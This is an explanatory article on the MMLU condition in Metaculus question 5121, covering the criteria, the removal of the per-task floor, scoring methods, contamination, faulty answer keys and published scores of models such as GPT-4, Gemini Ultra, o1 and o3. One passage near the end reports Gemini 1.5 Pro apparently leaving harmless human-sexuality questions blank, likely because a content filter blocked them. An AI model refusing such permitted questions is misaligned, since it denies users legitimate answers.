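# The MMLU threshold in Metaculus question 5121 and how AI models have measured up to it

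## What the Metaculus question requires and how its MMLU condition changed

Metaculus is an American forecasting website, founded in 2015, whose users predict future events. Question 5121, one of its best known, asks when the first "general AI system" will be devised, tested and publicly announced. People who write about AI often quote its forecast as a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the loose name for AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. Matthew Barnett, who researches AI forecasting, wrote the question, which opened in August 2020. About 1,900 people have forecast on it. The estimate on the question's page, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, was 15 April 2030 in early December 2026.

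Every Metaculus question has resolution criteria, the published rules for when it is settled and with what answer. Metaculus staff, known as admins, interpret those rules and settle the question. Until then, Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a community prediction. For a question about a date, people usually quote the median, the date by which the community thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened.

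The forecast for Metaculus question 5121 is about what its criteria describe, which may differ from what a reader means by AGI. The criteria set four conditions. One is a score on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. That condition has become easier to meet since 2025.

### Four conditions for one system

A full copy of the older criteria survives on Manifold, a prediction-market site. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a market that mirrors the Metaculus question and settles by the same rules. To count as a general AI system there, a system has to meet these conditions:

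- It reliably passes a two-hour Turing test, a conversation (here with images and audio as well as text) in which human judges ask difficult questions meant to expose the machine.
- Given suitable robotic hardware and human-readable instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or does something equivalent.
- It scores at least 75% in every MMLU task and 90% on average. ("Task" is the usual word for one of the exam's 57 subjects.)
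- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming problems, with its first answer to each.

A single system has to do all of this, so a chatbot that passes the exam and a separate robot that builds the car would not count. The criteria call such a system "unified". Its parts must work together closely enough for it to justify an exam answer when asked, say, or to report its progress aloud and identify objects while it builds the car. Barnett adds that this requirement is meant to rule out a set of specialised programs "cobbled together" to pass these particular tests, and is not really an extra test of introspection.

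How integrated the system must be is a matter of judgment. If a language model leaves the car assembly to a separate robot-control program and describes the work as it happens, it could satisfy the example in the definition, but a sceptic might still see two connected systems rather than one.

The question resolves when the first of three things happens: someone demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria, the developers of an existing system state confidently and credibly that it can meet them, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decides by majority vote. In each case, the answer is the date on which the system and its capabilities first became public, which may be well before the question resolves. Because a credible statement is enough, a developer need not publish scores for all 57 MMLU subjects.

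The Turing test and model car conditions accept a "sufficiently similar" demonstration, but the MMLU and APPS conditions each require a specific score on a named dataset. Read literally, the MMLU condition requires someone to test the system on MMLU itself, so even a brilliant result on a harder exam would not satisfy it. The APPS condition also rules out generating several answers and keeping the best, but the MMLU condition has no rule about how testers should put the questions, which matters a good deal once developers start reporting scores obtained in different ways.

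These criteria cannot be the ones forecasters first saw in August 2020, because the MMLU paper appeared that September, APPS followed in 2021, and the car in the criteria is a "circa-2021" model. Someone had therefore revised the criteria at least once before the MMLU condition changed.

### The exam, as it looked in 2020

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) built MMLU, described in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, because models were quickly outscoring humans on earlier tests. GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, came out in 2018, and the top models beat the human scores within a year. They did the same on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, in about the same time. Other tests of the time covered common sense that nearly every child has, and Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test subjects that people have to study.

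Graduate and undergraduate students gathered 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources. Some were practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination, which American universities use for postgraduate admissions, and for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Others were written for undergraduate courses or for readers of Oxford University Press books. The 57 tasks range from elementary mathematics to professional law, and a few subjects appear at more than one level. For instance, High School Psychology has questions like those in Advanced Placement exams, while Professional Psychology draws on practice material for the psychologists' licensing exam. Each task has at least 100 test questions.

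Every question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. One legal example shows that the questions can still be difficult. A salesman ignores a sign warning trespassers to proceed at their own risk, drives towards a house, and is injured by an explosive charge buried in the driveway. The candidate has to decide whether the salesman can recover damages from the owner, and each option gives a different condition or reason for its yes or no.

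To test GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, the researchers gave it a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples and then the question. Testing with five solved examples is called five-shot. The model's answer was whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it assigned the highest probability. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than chance. The largest, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 43.9% with solved examples and about 37.7% without them.

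The best score in the paper, 48.9%, came from UnifiedQA, a much smaller model with 11 billion parameters. Its developers had trained it further on other question-answering datasets.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested workers with no special training, whom they recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. These workers scored 34.5%. The researchers did not test experts but estimated that they would score about 89.8%. Where they could, they based the estimate on the 95th-percentile score on the real exam, which is around 87% for the medical licensing questions. Where no such figure existed, they made an educated guess.

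Raw percentages overstate how much weak candidates know on a test with four options per question, because some guesses are correct. A candidate who knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest has an expected score of *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so *k* = (score − 0.25)/0.75. Real candidates can often eliminate an option or two, so this formula is only approximate, but it gives a fairer idea of the gaps between scores.

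| Candidate or threshold | Accuracy | Share known, if the rest is blind guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 25% | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk workers | 34.5% | 13% |
| GPT-3, largest version | 43.9% | 25% |
| UnifiedQA | 48.9% | 32% |
| Per-task floor | 75% | 67% |
| Estimated expert level | 89.8% | 86% |
| Mean requirement | 90% | 87% |

By this reckoning the best model of 2020 knew about a third of the material, and the mean requirement called for almost nine tenths.

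The 90% figure is practically the same as the estimate for experts, which combines the scores of strong candidates from separate exams. To match it, one person would have to be near the top in medicine, law, accounting and the rest of the 57 tasks. The criteria describe all four conditions as "completable by at least some humans", but this is doubtful for the MMLU condition, at least for a person working without reference books.

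The per-task floor looked remote for a different reason. A model had to meet it even in its worst subject, whatever its average, and the models of 2020 were very uneven. GPT-3's accuracy ranged from 69% in US Foreign Policy to 26% in College Chemistry, where random guessing would get about 25%. Even its best score was below the 75% floor, so it would have failed in all 57 tasks. UnifiedQA reached 82.5% in marketing, its strongest subject, but averaged only 40.2% across science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

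Nine of GPT-3's ten worst tasks were in those fields and relied on mathematics or calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that the model learned facts more easily than procedures. For example, it could complete the standard mnemonic for the order of arithmetic operations but then answer 3 to (1 + 1) × 2. GPT-3 also scored especially low on Professional Law and on Moral Scenarios, which asks the model to judge everyday conduct. A developer aiming to exceed 75% on every task would have had to fix several unrelated weaknesses.

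The researchers thought their test would probably be "an enduring and informative goalpost". Metaculus began using it as one almost at once, opening a separate question about MMLU alone on 28 September 2020. The forecasting company Hypermind later asked its participants to predict the best MMLU score as of 30 June 2022. The actual figure was 67.5%, well above their prediction intervals, according to Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*. That average was still lower than the score the older criteria required on every task.

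### From two numbers to one

In February 2025, the Metaculus criteria still set two MMLU requirements, a minimum of 75% in each task and a mean of 90%. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves a copy of the page from 15 March 2026, which no longer includes the 75% minimum and requires only "at least 90% mean accuracy across all tasks". The wording of the Turing-test and model-car conditions is unchanged in that copy.

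The edit was therefore made between February 2025 and mid-March 2026. Neither its exact date nor the admins' reason for dropping the floor has come to light. In the March 2026 text, the link for the model car leads to an archived web page from 9 January 2025, so someone worked on the criteria on or after that day. That could easily have been a separate repair to a dead link, and it doesn't narrow the window for the MMLU change.

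A 90% mean over 57 tasks allows a system to lose 570 percentage points in total, an average of 10 per task. The older wording also limited the loss in any one task to 25 points. The newer wording removes that limit, so the 570 points can be spread across the tasks in any way.

A model that scores only 50% in virology fails the older condition, however well it does on the other tasks. To pass the newer one, it needs to average about 90.7% on the other 56 tasks, barely more than it would have needed anyway. A model could even score at chance on seven tasks and still pass the newer condition if it averaged 99.1% on the remaining 50. No real model is likely to have that profile, especially since some of the dataset's answer keys are wrong.

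The floor was thus the part of the condition that tested for breadth. Hendrycks and colleagues had a similar aim for the exam, which they hoped would expose a model's blind spots. Without the floor, a blind spot lowers a model's score by a few tenths of a point.

The edit's effect on when the question resolves depends on the other three conditions, because a system has to meet all four. If robots learn to build the model car years after some system has reached 75% in every MMLU task, the edit will not have changed the answer. It would matter if a system met the other three conditions but scored too low in one subject for the older MMLU criteria. In that case, the newer criteria would close a question that the older ones would have kept open.

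## How to work out whether a score meets the threshold

Developers usually announce a single MMLU percentage. Two ways of averaging are common, so a reader has to know which one the developer used before comparing the percentage with the mean requirement.

### Two averages

The question average is the share of all test questions that a model answers correctly. The task average is the mean of the 57 task scores, so each task counts equally. The two averages differ because some tasks have many more questions than others. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) lists 1,534 of the 14,042 test questions under professional law and only 100 under each of ten other tasks.

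Suppose a model improves from 75% to 85% in professional law and stays the same everywhere else. It answers about 153 more questions correctly, which adds 1.1 points to its question average, but its task average rises by only 10/57, or 0.18 points. A 10-point improvement in college chemistry, which has 100 questions, also adds 0.18 points to the task average but only 0.07 to the question average.

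The criteria require "90% mean accuracy across all tasks", which most naturally means the task average. There is also a case for the question average, since Hendrycks and colleagues seem to have used it. They computed accuracy "across all examples and tasks" and labelled their main results "average weighted accuracy".

The choice of average can move a score by a point or two. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) gives both averages for six small open models, and the task average is higher every time, by 1.1 to 2.1 points. A likely reason is that the two largest tasks, professional law and moral scenarios, are hard for many models. The question average can also be higher. Meta's *Llama 3 Evaluation Details* states that the company's headline scores are task averages and lists the question averages separately. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the five-shot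 question average was 87.7%, compared with a headline score of 87.3%.

No fixed correction converts one average into the other. If a developer reports 89% or 91% without saying which average it used, it is unclear whether the score meets the mean requirement, but at 94% the choice hardly matters.

### The weakest task

The older wording also requires at least 75% in every task. Neither average shows whether a model meets this requirement, so a reader needs all 57 task scores to check it. Qwen3 8B, the strongest of those six small models, had a task average of 76.4%, but its task scores ranged from 45.0% to 93.8%.

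Some independent testers publish scores for each task. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, released a breakdown by task for each model they tested with HELM, Stanford's software for evaluating language models, along with every prompt and answer. HELM Lite, a separate leaderboard, uses only five of the 57 tasks, so its MMLU score can't be used to check either part of the condition.

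Even a full breakdown is noisy, because 100 questions are a small sample of a subject. If a model would correctly answer a share *p* of an endless supply of similar questions, its score on *n* of them has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With a true accuracy of 75% and 100 questions, the standard error is 4.3 points, so the model could easily score 70% or 80%. In professional law, which has more questions, it is only 1.1 points at the same accuracy. Both averages are much less noisy. For a model with 90% accuracy in every task, their standard errors are about 0.3 points or less.

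The lowest of a model's 57 task scores is especially likely to be affected by bad luck. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of the ten tasks with 100 questions, its chance of scoring below 75% is about 9% in any particular one, but about 60% in at least one of the ten. A score of 73% in one small task is therefore poor evidence of a real weakness. It would still fail the older condition, though, because the criteria are based on the score on this dataset, with no allowance for luck.

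### Testing methods

The testing method, which the criteria leave open for MMLU, can change a score by more than the choice of average does.

Hugging Face's 2023 article *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs for running the same five-shot test. Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% with the original program from Hendrycks and colleagues, 63.7% with HELM, and 48.8% with a third from the research group EleutherAI.

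The programs determined a model's answer in different ways. The original program compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, so a model could get the point even if it would have written some other word. HELM required the model to write the correct letter. EleutherAI's program compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each with its letter and text. The ranking also changed, with Falcon-40B beating LLaMA-65B on EleutherAI's program but losing to it on the other two. EleutherAI's program has since changed to match the original.

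Mai and Liang later tested 25 models with prompts as similar as they could make them. Many results were close to the developers' figures, but some differed by as much as 5 points. Anthropic's Claude 2.1, for example, scored 73.5% instead of the reported 78.5%. Formatting was part of the problem, as Claude 3 kept replying in complete sentences until the researchers added an instruction to answer with a single letter.

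Letting a model reason first, or answer repeatedly, can affect its score even more. Mai and Liang point out that Google's Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% five-shot but 90.04% with a method called uncertainty-routed chain of thought. In this method, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer many times, and the testers take the majority answer if enough of the attempts agree. Otherwise, they use the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next word.

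A score like that seems to count, although the admins could decide otherwise. The criteria name only the dataset from Hendrycks and colleagues. The best argument against counting the score is that they tested models without any written reasoning, and a reader might take their method to be part of the test. But the APPS condition restricts repeated attempts, which suggests that whoever wrote the criteria could have added a similar rule for MMLU and didn't. Majority voting also differs from what the APPS rule forbids, which is keeping the best of several programs after checking which one works. A vote produces one final answer without using the answer key.

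### Questions in the training data

A model may also score well because it memorized the questions. MMLU's questions came from free websites, so copies were online before the test existed, and developers train language models on huge collections of web pages. When test questions appear in the training data, researchers call it contamination. The criteria have no rule about this, so a contaminated score could still meet the condition, but it would be weaker evidence that the model knows the subjects.

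Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, searched the web for MMLU's test questions and checked whether the matching pages were in Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training. They found 29.1% of the questions there, and 24.3% together with the correct answer.

OpenAI's own estimate was far lower. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) puts the overlap between MMLU and GPT-4's pre-training data at about 0.6%, based on 1,000 randomly chosen questions. The two figures measure different things. Developers may filter out pages that appear in Common Crawl. OpenAI also looked for identical strings of text, while Li and colleagues allowed small changes of wording. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI's check left out the later stages of training, too.

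String matching can miss a lot of test questions in training data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on Nvidia's open models, describes problems from a mathematics test that appeared in training data in Chinese translation, some of them changed to ask for a different quantity derived from the original answer. These problems shared almost no text with the test but still revealed the answers, so the developers removed them.

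Li and colleagues tested whether contamination raises MMLU scores by comparing models' accuracy on the questions they had found online with accuracy on the rest, and saw no consistent gain. The same comparison on C-Eval, a Chinese exam dataset, showed gains of up to 14 points. Even if a model had memorised the answers to all 24.3% of the MMLU questions found online, it would still need 86.8% on the others to score 90% overall, so memorisation would have added about 3 points. That calculation leaves out reworded copies and anything posted since 2023.

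Studies that change the questions report larger drops, but these drops are hard to interpret. In *MMLU-CF*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a new test from other websites, reworded the questions and kept half of them private. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on it, compared with 88.0% on MMLU. But the researchers also deliberately chose harder questions and often replaced one of the options with "None of the other choices", so contamination explains only an unknown part of the gap.

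In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions to describe key people or things without naming them. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. But indirect descriptions can make questions harder for anyone, and the scores on the original questions look wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, got only 29.2% on them, barely above guessing, which suggests a problem with how the researchers ran it or read its answers.

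In another, more telling experiment, they hid one of the wrong options in a question and asked the model to supply it. On average, the models reproduced the missing option word for word 14.2% of the time. Some wrong options are easy to predict, such as the next number in a series, but this is unlikely to explain every match. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar test of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. These newer models reproduced hidden options more often on older benchmarks, including part of MMLU's harder successor MMLU-Pro, than on freshly written questions. The experiment did not cover MMLU itself.

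Models have probably memorised some of MMLU, but nobody has shown that this raises scores by more than a few points. A gain of that size would cast doubt on what a score of 91% means, but would matter much less at 60%.

### Wrong answer keys

Some of MMLU's answer keys are wrong, so a model can lose points for a correct answer. In 2023, Philip L and Joshua Stapleton of the YouTube channel AI Explained found many faulty questions while testing their own system, and they made a video with "Major Benchmark Broken" in its title. Some of the questions lacked essential context, apparently because of copying mistakes, and others had ambiguous or wrong answers.

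In an online discussion of the video, one commenter objected that almost every dataset has some wrong answers in its key (label noise). The commenter put the usual rate at roughly 10% for four-option datasets written by crowdworkers and guessed that MMLU's was 1–2%, which would be a flaw but not enough to call the test broken. The discussion also covered the video's point that label noise matters more as models approach 100%.

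Gema and colleagues then measured the error rate. Fourteen experts checked 100 randomly chosen questions from each task, 5,700 in all, and looked for the original source wherever they could. The resulting dataset is called MMLU-Redux. Weighting the tasks by size, the researchers estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error. They found errors in 57 of the 100 virology questions.

Not all of these errors lower a model's score. The experts sorted them into five types, and the last column below shows how each type affects the score of a model that always gives the true answer when there is one.

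| Error | Share of all questions | Virology, out of 100 | Likely effect on the model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | 14 | May still get the point |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | 2 | May still get the point |
| No correct option | 0.62% | 4 | Gets the point only by luck |
| Several correct options | 1.54% | 4 | Gets the point if it picks the one in the key |
| Wrong option in the key | 1.42% | 33 | Loses the point |

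The commenter's guess of 1–2% was about right for wrong answer keys across the whole test, but the commenter didn't anticipate how many of them would be in one task.

Let *w* be the share of a task's questions whose answer key is wrong. A model that always gives the true answer is marked wrong on those questions, so its score is at most 1 − *w*. It can reach 75% only if *w* is at most 25%.

In virology *w* is about 33%, so this ideal model scores at most 67% and falls below the per-task floor. If it also gets no credit for the four questions with no correct option, it scores 63%. Ten leading models of the time showed much the same pattern, scoring 55% to 60% in virology as a whole but 86% to 93% on the questions without errors.

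The experts checked only 100 of virology's 166 questions, so the true share could differ somewhat. But a score of 75% is possible only if no more than 41 of the 166 keys are wrong. The 66 unchecked questions would then have to contain 8 wrong keys or fewer, which is very unlikely because the rate in the sample suggests about 22. The experts' judgments are a larger source of doubt, because they agreed less about virology than about some other tasks. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.67 for virology and 0.92 for college chemistry.

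If the estimate is right, a model can reach 75% in virology only by matching some of the wrong answers in the answer key. A model that did so consistently would most likely have memorised them, so a pass on this task would be a reason to suspect contamination. Gema and colleagues saw a possible sign of memorisation in professional law and formal logic, where some models did as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. But most of the faulty questions in those tasks have several correct options, so a model can often match the key on them without having seen it.

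The experts checked all 100 college chemistry questions and found 21 with wrong answer keys and 2 with no correct option. A model that loses those 23 points can make only two mistakes on the other 77 questions and still meet the threshold. No other task had more than 6 wrong keys per 100 questions.

Wrong answer keys matter much less for the mean requirement. They limit the ideal model to about 98.6% on the question average and 98.1% on the task average, where virology counts for more. Even if the model lost every question with any kind of error, it would score about 94% on either average. To reach a 90% task average, a real model would need to answer roughly 92% of the correctly keyed questions, assuming it never matches a wrong key. That is difficult but possible, so wrong keys don't prevent a model from meeting the newer wording, which has only the mean requirement.

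## What GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, o1 and later models scored

OpenAI's o1 scored above 90% on MMLU in 2024 with a single answer to each question, and several later models have done the same. These scores meet the mean requirement. The per-task floor of 75% is much harder to meet, and no known published results show a model reaching it in all 57 tasks.

| Model | Date | Mean and testing method | Task scores | Mean requirement | Per-task floor |
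|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86.4%, five-shot | As low as 55% (college chemistry) | Not met | Not met |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 83.7%, five-shot; 90.04%, 32 sampled answers | No breakdown known | Depends on the method | Not shown |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 90.8%, one answer after reasoning | No breakdown known | Met | Not shown |
| o1 | Announced September 2024 | 92.3%, one answer after reasoning | OpenAI charted seven of 57 | Met | Not shown |
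| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 90.8%, one answer after reasoning | No breakdown known | Met | Not shown |
| o3 | April 2025 | 92.9% to 93.4%, one answer after reasoning | No breakdown known | Met | Not shown |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 90.0%, reasoning model | No breakdown known | Met, barely | Not shown |

### GPT-4

Before GPT-4, the best few-shot score from a language model was 70.7%, and a model with extra training for such tests had reached 75.2%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% five-shot, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, still 3.6 points below the mean requirement.

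OpenAI ran this test on the base model, before the further training that turned GPT-4 into a chat assistant. When Mai and Liang tested the public version from June 2023 with HELM, it scored only 82.4%.

GPT-4 also fell below the 75% per-task minimum in three of the five tasks for which Gema and colleagues list its HELM scores: college chemistry (55%), virology (60%) and professional law (73%). In the other two, it scored 87% (logical fallacies) and 91% (human sexuality).

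### Gemini Ultra and the 32-sample method

Nine months later, Google's *Gemini* (2023) presented Gemini Ultra as the first model to beat the estimated expert level of 89.8% on MMLU. Its score of 90.04% came from uncertainty-routed chain of thought, with 32 attempts at each question. The most common answer counts only if it appears in a required share of the attempts. Otherwise, the testers use the answer the model gives without written reasoning.

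Google chose the required share using MMLU's validation questions, which are separate from the test questions. If the required share were 20 votes out of 32, an answer of C with 26 votes would be final. If C got 13 votes, B got 11 and A got 8, no answer would reach 20, so the final answer would be the one the model gives without reasoning, which could be B.

The fallback makes a surprising difference:

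| How Gemini Ultra's answer is chosen | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Always the immediate answer | 84.0% |
| Always the vote of 32 attempts | 85.0% |
| The vote if enough attempts agree, otherwise the immediate answer | 90.0% |

The third method scored 5 points higher than the second. These two methods can differ only on questions where the attempts disagreed, so the immediate answers to those questions were right much more often than the votes. The third method also scored 6 points higher than the first, and that gain comes only from questions where the attempts agreed.

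Oddly, reasoning helped a lot on some questions and hurt a lot on others. Perhaps the questions where it hurt mostly test recall, and the model's first answer was often right. Memorised answers would produce the same pattern, though Google had searched its training data for test questions and removed those it found.

Whether Gemini Ultra met the mean requirement depends on whether this method counts. The criteria don't rule it out, so read literally, the model passed, but only narrowly. If 90.04% is the average over all 14,042 questions, Gemini Ultra answered only about six more correctly than it needed to, and its average across tasks could easily have been below 90%. If only the original five-shot method counts, it fell 6.3 points short, with a score of 83.7%.

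Mai and Liang criticised Google for a blog post that compared Gemini Ultra's 90.04% with GPT-4's five-shot score. When both models were tested five-shot, GPT-4 scored higher. Google also tried the 32-sample method on GPT-4, which reached 87.3%, still below the threshold.

There is no known breakdown of Gemini Ultra's score by task. Mai and Liang's results include the smaller Gemini Pro but not Ultra.

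### o1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. It was the company's first reasoning model, meaning one trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. At first, most people could use only an early version, o1-preview. The full model followed in December.

OpenAI has published conflicting MMLU scores for o1-preview and o1. The results table in the original announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024), lists 92.3% for o1-preview and 90.8% for o1. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) lists 90.8% for o1-preview and 92.3% for o1.

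The system card is probably right. Thompson (2024), in *The Memo*, listed 90.8% for the preview and 92.3% for the final model within hours of the announcement. OpenAI's public testing library, *simple-evals*, also lists 90.8% for o1-preview, but 91.8% for o1.

Whichever table is correct, both versions meet the mean requirement. They answered each question once, without solved examples, so their scores don't depend on a voting scheme. The full model's margin of about two points is as large as nearly all the gaps between task and question averages in the published comparisons.

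There is little evidence on whether o1 met the per-task floor. OpenAI reported that o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 tasks and charted seven of them as examples. Seven scores can't show that o1 passed all 57 tasks, and beating GPT-4o doesn't guarantee a pass in subjects where GPT-4o is weak. On HELM, GPT-4o scored 60% in virology and 61% in college chemistry. If o1 had scored 10 points higher in each, it would still have failed both tasks.

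### 2025 and 2026

By early 2025, models could reach 90% without o1's special training. The table in *simple-evals* lists GPT-4.5 at 90.8% and GPT-4.1 at 90.2%. Neither is a reasoning model, although the test's instructions tell the model to reason before answering. OpenAI's next major reasoning model, o3, scored 92.9%, or 93.3% when set to reason for longer.

OpenAI's *Open models* page, which is about models anyone can download, lists a slightly higher score of 93.4% for o3. That appears to be the highest mean English MMLU score any developer has published. The page also lists 90.0% for gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable model that can run on a single 80 GB graphics processor.

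Scores on that page don't always match OpenAI's other figures. It lists o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, at 93.0%, while *simple-evals* lists it at 90.0% to 90.3% for most settings. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b matches or exceeds o4-mini on MMLU, which fits a score of about 90% for o4-mini but not 93.0%. For o3, the two sources differ by only a few tenths of a point and lead to the same verdict.

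Websites that collect scores from many developers are less reliable sources for the record score. LLM Stats ranks GPT-5 first of 100 models with 92.5%, even though OpenAI had published a higher score for o3. The site lists 99 of its results as self-reported and none as verified.

At the other extreme, LLM Reference's *MMLU* lists a top score of 98.0%, with no record of who ran the test or with what software. Without more detail, this score is weak evidence, because wrong answer keys limit even an ideal model to about 98% to 99%. A real model at 98.0% would have to be almost perfect or match some of the wrong keys.

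Developers have good reason to lose interest in MMLU. Between o1 and o3, the MMLU score in *simple-evals* rose by only 1.1 points, while the score on GPQA, a set of much harder science questions, rose by 7.1. At 93.4%, o3 was close to the roughly 94% that a model can score on MMLU from its sound questions alone, so further gains are weak evidence of which model is better.

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that it would stop adding new models to *simple-evals*, but it still published MMLU scores for gpt-oss a month later. Some developers of open models were still using the test in 2026. In July of that year, for example, LLM Reference recorded a five-shot score of 88.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

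### Related tests that don't settle the question

Newer models often have scores on tests with names similar to MMLU. The question's criteria require a score on the original English dataset, so these results are indirect evidence at best.

For o1's multilingual MMLU results, OpenAI hired professional translators to translate the test's questions into 14 languages. o1's scores ranged from 75.4% in Yoruba to 89.9% in Spanish, with an average of 87.7%. It scored 92.3% in English, so anyone who used the multilingual average would wrongly conclude that o1 fails the mean requirement.

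MMLU-Pro is a harder test with ten options per question instead of four. According to LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test* page, which also describes related tests, it has over 12,000 questions in 14 subject areas and lowers accuracy by 16–33% compared with MMLU. MMLU-Pro doesn't keep MMLU's 57 tasks as separate subjects, so its scores can't show whether a model meets the per-task floor.

MMLU-Pro scores can still suggest how recent models would do on the mean requirement. On Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* leaderboard, last updated on 1 September 2026 and since archived, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is first with 92.38%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 91.59%. Models that do this well on the harder test would very probably score above 90% on MMLU too.

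MMLU-Redux takes all its questions from MMLU, but people use it to find or remove faulty ones, and removing them can raise a score substantially. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, scored 57% on the whole virology task, which fails the per-task floor, but 93% on the sound virology questions in MMLU-Redux, which would pass it easily.

### How close any model has come to the per-task floor

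HELM provides the best evidence on individual tasks, because its testers use nearly the same prompts for every model. Gema and colleagues compared HELM's results for ten leading models of 2023 and 2024 with the models' accuracy on sound questions only. The table shows six of the ten, with the sound-question score in brackets.

| Model | Virology | College chemistry | Professional law |
|---|---|---|---|
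| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 60% (91%) | 59% (73%) | 75% (77%) |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 60% (91%) | 61% (71%) | 72% (70%) |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 60% (86%) | 55% (75%) | 73% (68%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% (93%) | 60% (76%) | 70% (72%) |
| Qwen2 72B | 56% (88%) | 65% (68%) | 66% (74%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55% (91%) | 62% (72%) | 67% (67%) |

The best virology score is 60%, which was the highest on HELM's leaderboard at the time. That is about 100 correct answers out of 166, and the floor requires 125. The faulty answer key accounts for most of the shortfall.

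The models did have real weaknesses in the other two tasks, college chemistry and professional law, at least under HELM's conditions. The best college chemistry score is 65%, and seven of the ten models are still below 75% after the faulty questions are removed. In professional law, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaches 75%, and that figure is rounded. Nine of the ten are below 75% even on the sound questions.

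Those conditions make chemistry questions especially hard, because under HELM the model must answer with a letter immediately, without working through a calculation. Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 may well do much better, but errors in the answer keys would still affect their scores, especially in virology.

A model can also fail a task by not answering. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 37% in human sexuality on HELM, but 94% on the sound questions when Gema and colleagues tested it. The gap is too large for faulty questions to explain, and a more likely cause is a content filter that blocked some of the replies. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)*, a public table of 71 models' results, shows a blank answer from the same model to a harmless question about Judaism's view of sexuality, and blank answers count as wrong.

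That table covers 13,868 questions, slightly fewer than the full test. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first of 71 models with 87.6%, so none reaches 90% under HELM's conditions. The ranking gives only overall accuracy, but the underlying data also includes which questions each model got right.

Some of those results suggest further problems with the answer key. One legal question is about a state law that makes new candidates collect five times as many signatures as people who have run before. None of the 71 models chose the option in the key, although blind guessing would have produced about 18 matches. A wrong key or missing context is at least as plausible an explanation as a very tempting wrong option.

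A high average score does little to show whether o1, o3 and their successors passed every task. If o3's 93.4% is an average across tasks, o3 could have scored 65% in virology and still reached that figure by averaging only 93.9% in the other 56 tasks. Virology's answer key still makes a pass in every task unlikely.

Better knowledge of biology would not solve this problem. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released up to April 2025, running each model ten times on each test. On the text questions of a difficult virology exam, o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists. On MMLU's biology tasks, the models' scores levelled off well below 100%, which Justen took as a sign of errors in the test.

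## Whether forecasters and Metaculus staff have treated the condition as met

Metaculus admins have made no known ruling on the MMLU condition, and so far they haven't needed to. Question 5121 resolves only when a single system meets all four conditions, so it stays open if a model passes the exam but can't build the car. Under the criteria, the admins judge whether a Turing test was well designed, but there is no such clause for the MMLU condition, according to the copy that Longterm Wiki saved on 26 February 2026.

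A model can't qualify on another model's MMLU score. If a system builds the car in 2030, it will need its own score, or at least a credible statement from its developers, whatever o1 scored in 2024. The admins may therefore never have to decide whether Gemini Ultra's 32-sample score counted.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Metaculus has two other questions about MMLU alone, and Barnett, who wrote question 5121 and would sit on its committee, once bet money on a per-task version of the threshold.

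### Question 5276, on MMLU alone

Question 5276 asks when AI will achieve "competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields of expertise (MMLU)". It opened a month after question 5121 and can stay open until the end of 2040. In mid-2025, it had only 86 forecasters and a median forecast of 28 July 2025. The middle half of the forecast ran from 5 November 2024 to 5 September 2026. The question was still open then, and there is no known resolution since.

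A quarter of the probability was thus on dates that had already passed. Some forecasters may have believed that a model had reached the threshold and were waiting for staff to confirm it, or most may have stopped updating their forecasts. The second explanation seems more likely, because another copy from Metaculus, with a median of August 2025, still shows 86 forecasters.

Neither copy includes the score that counts as competency. The title resembles the MMLU condition in question 5121, which requires "high competency" in diverse fields, so the two questions may share a threshold.

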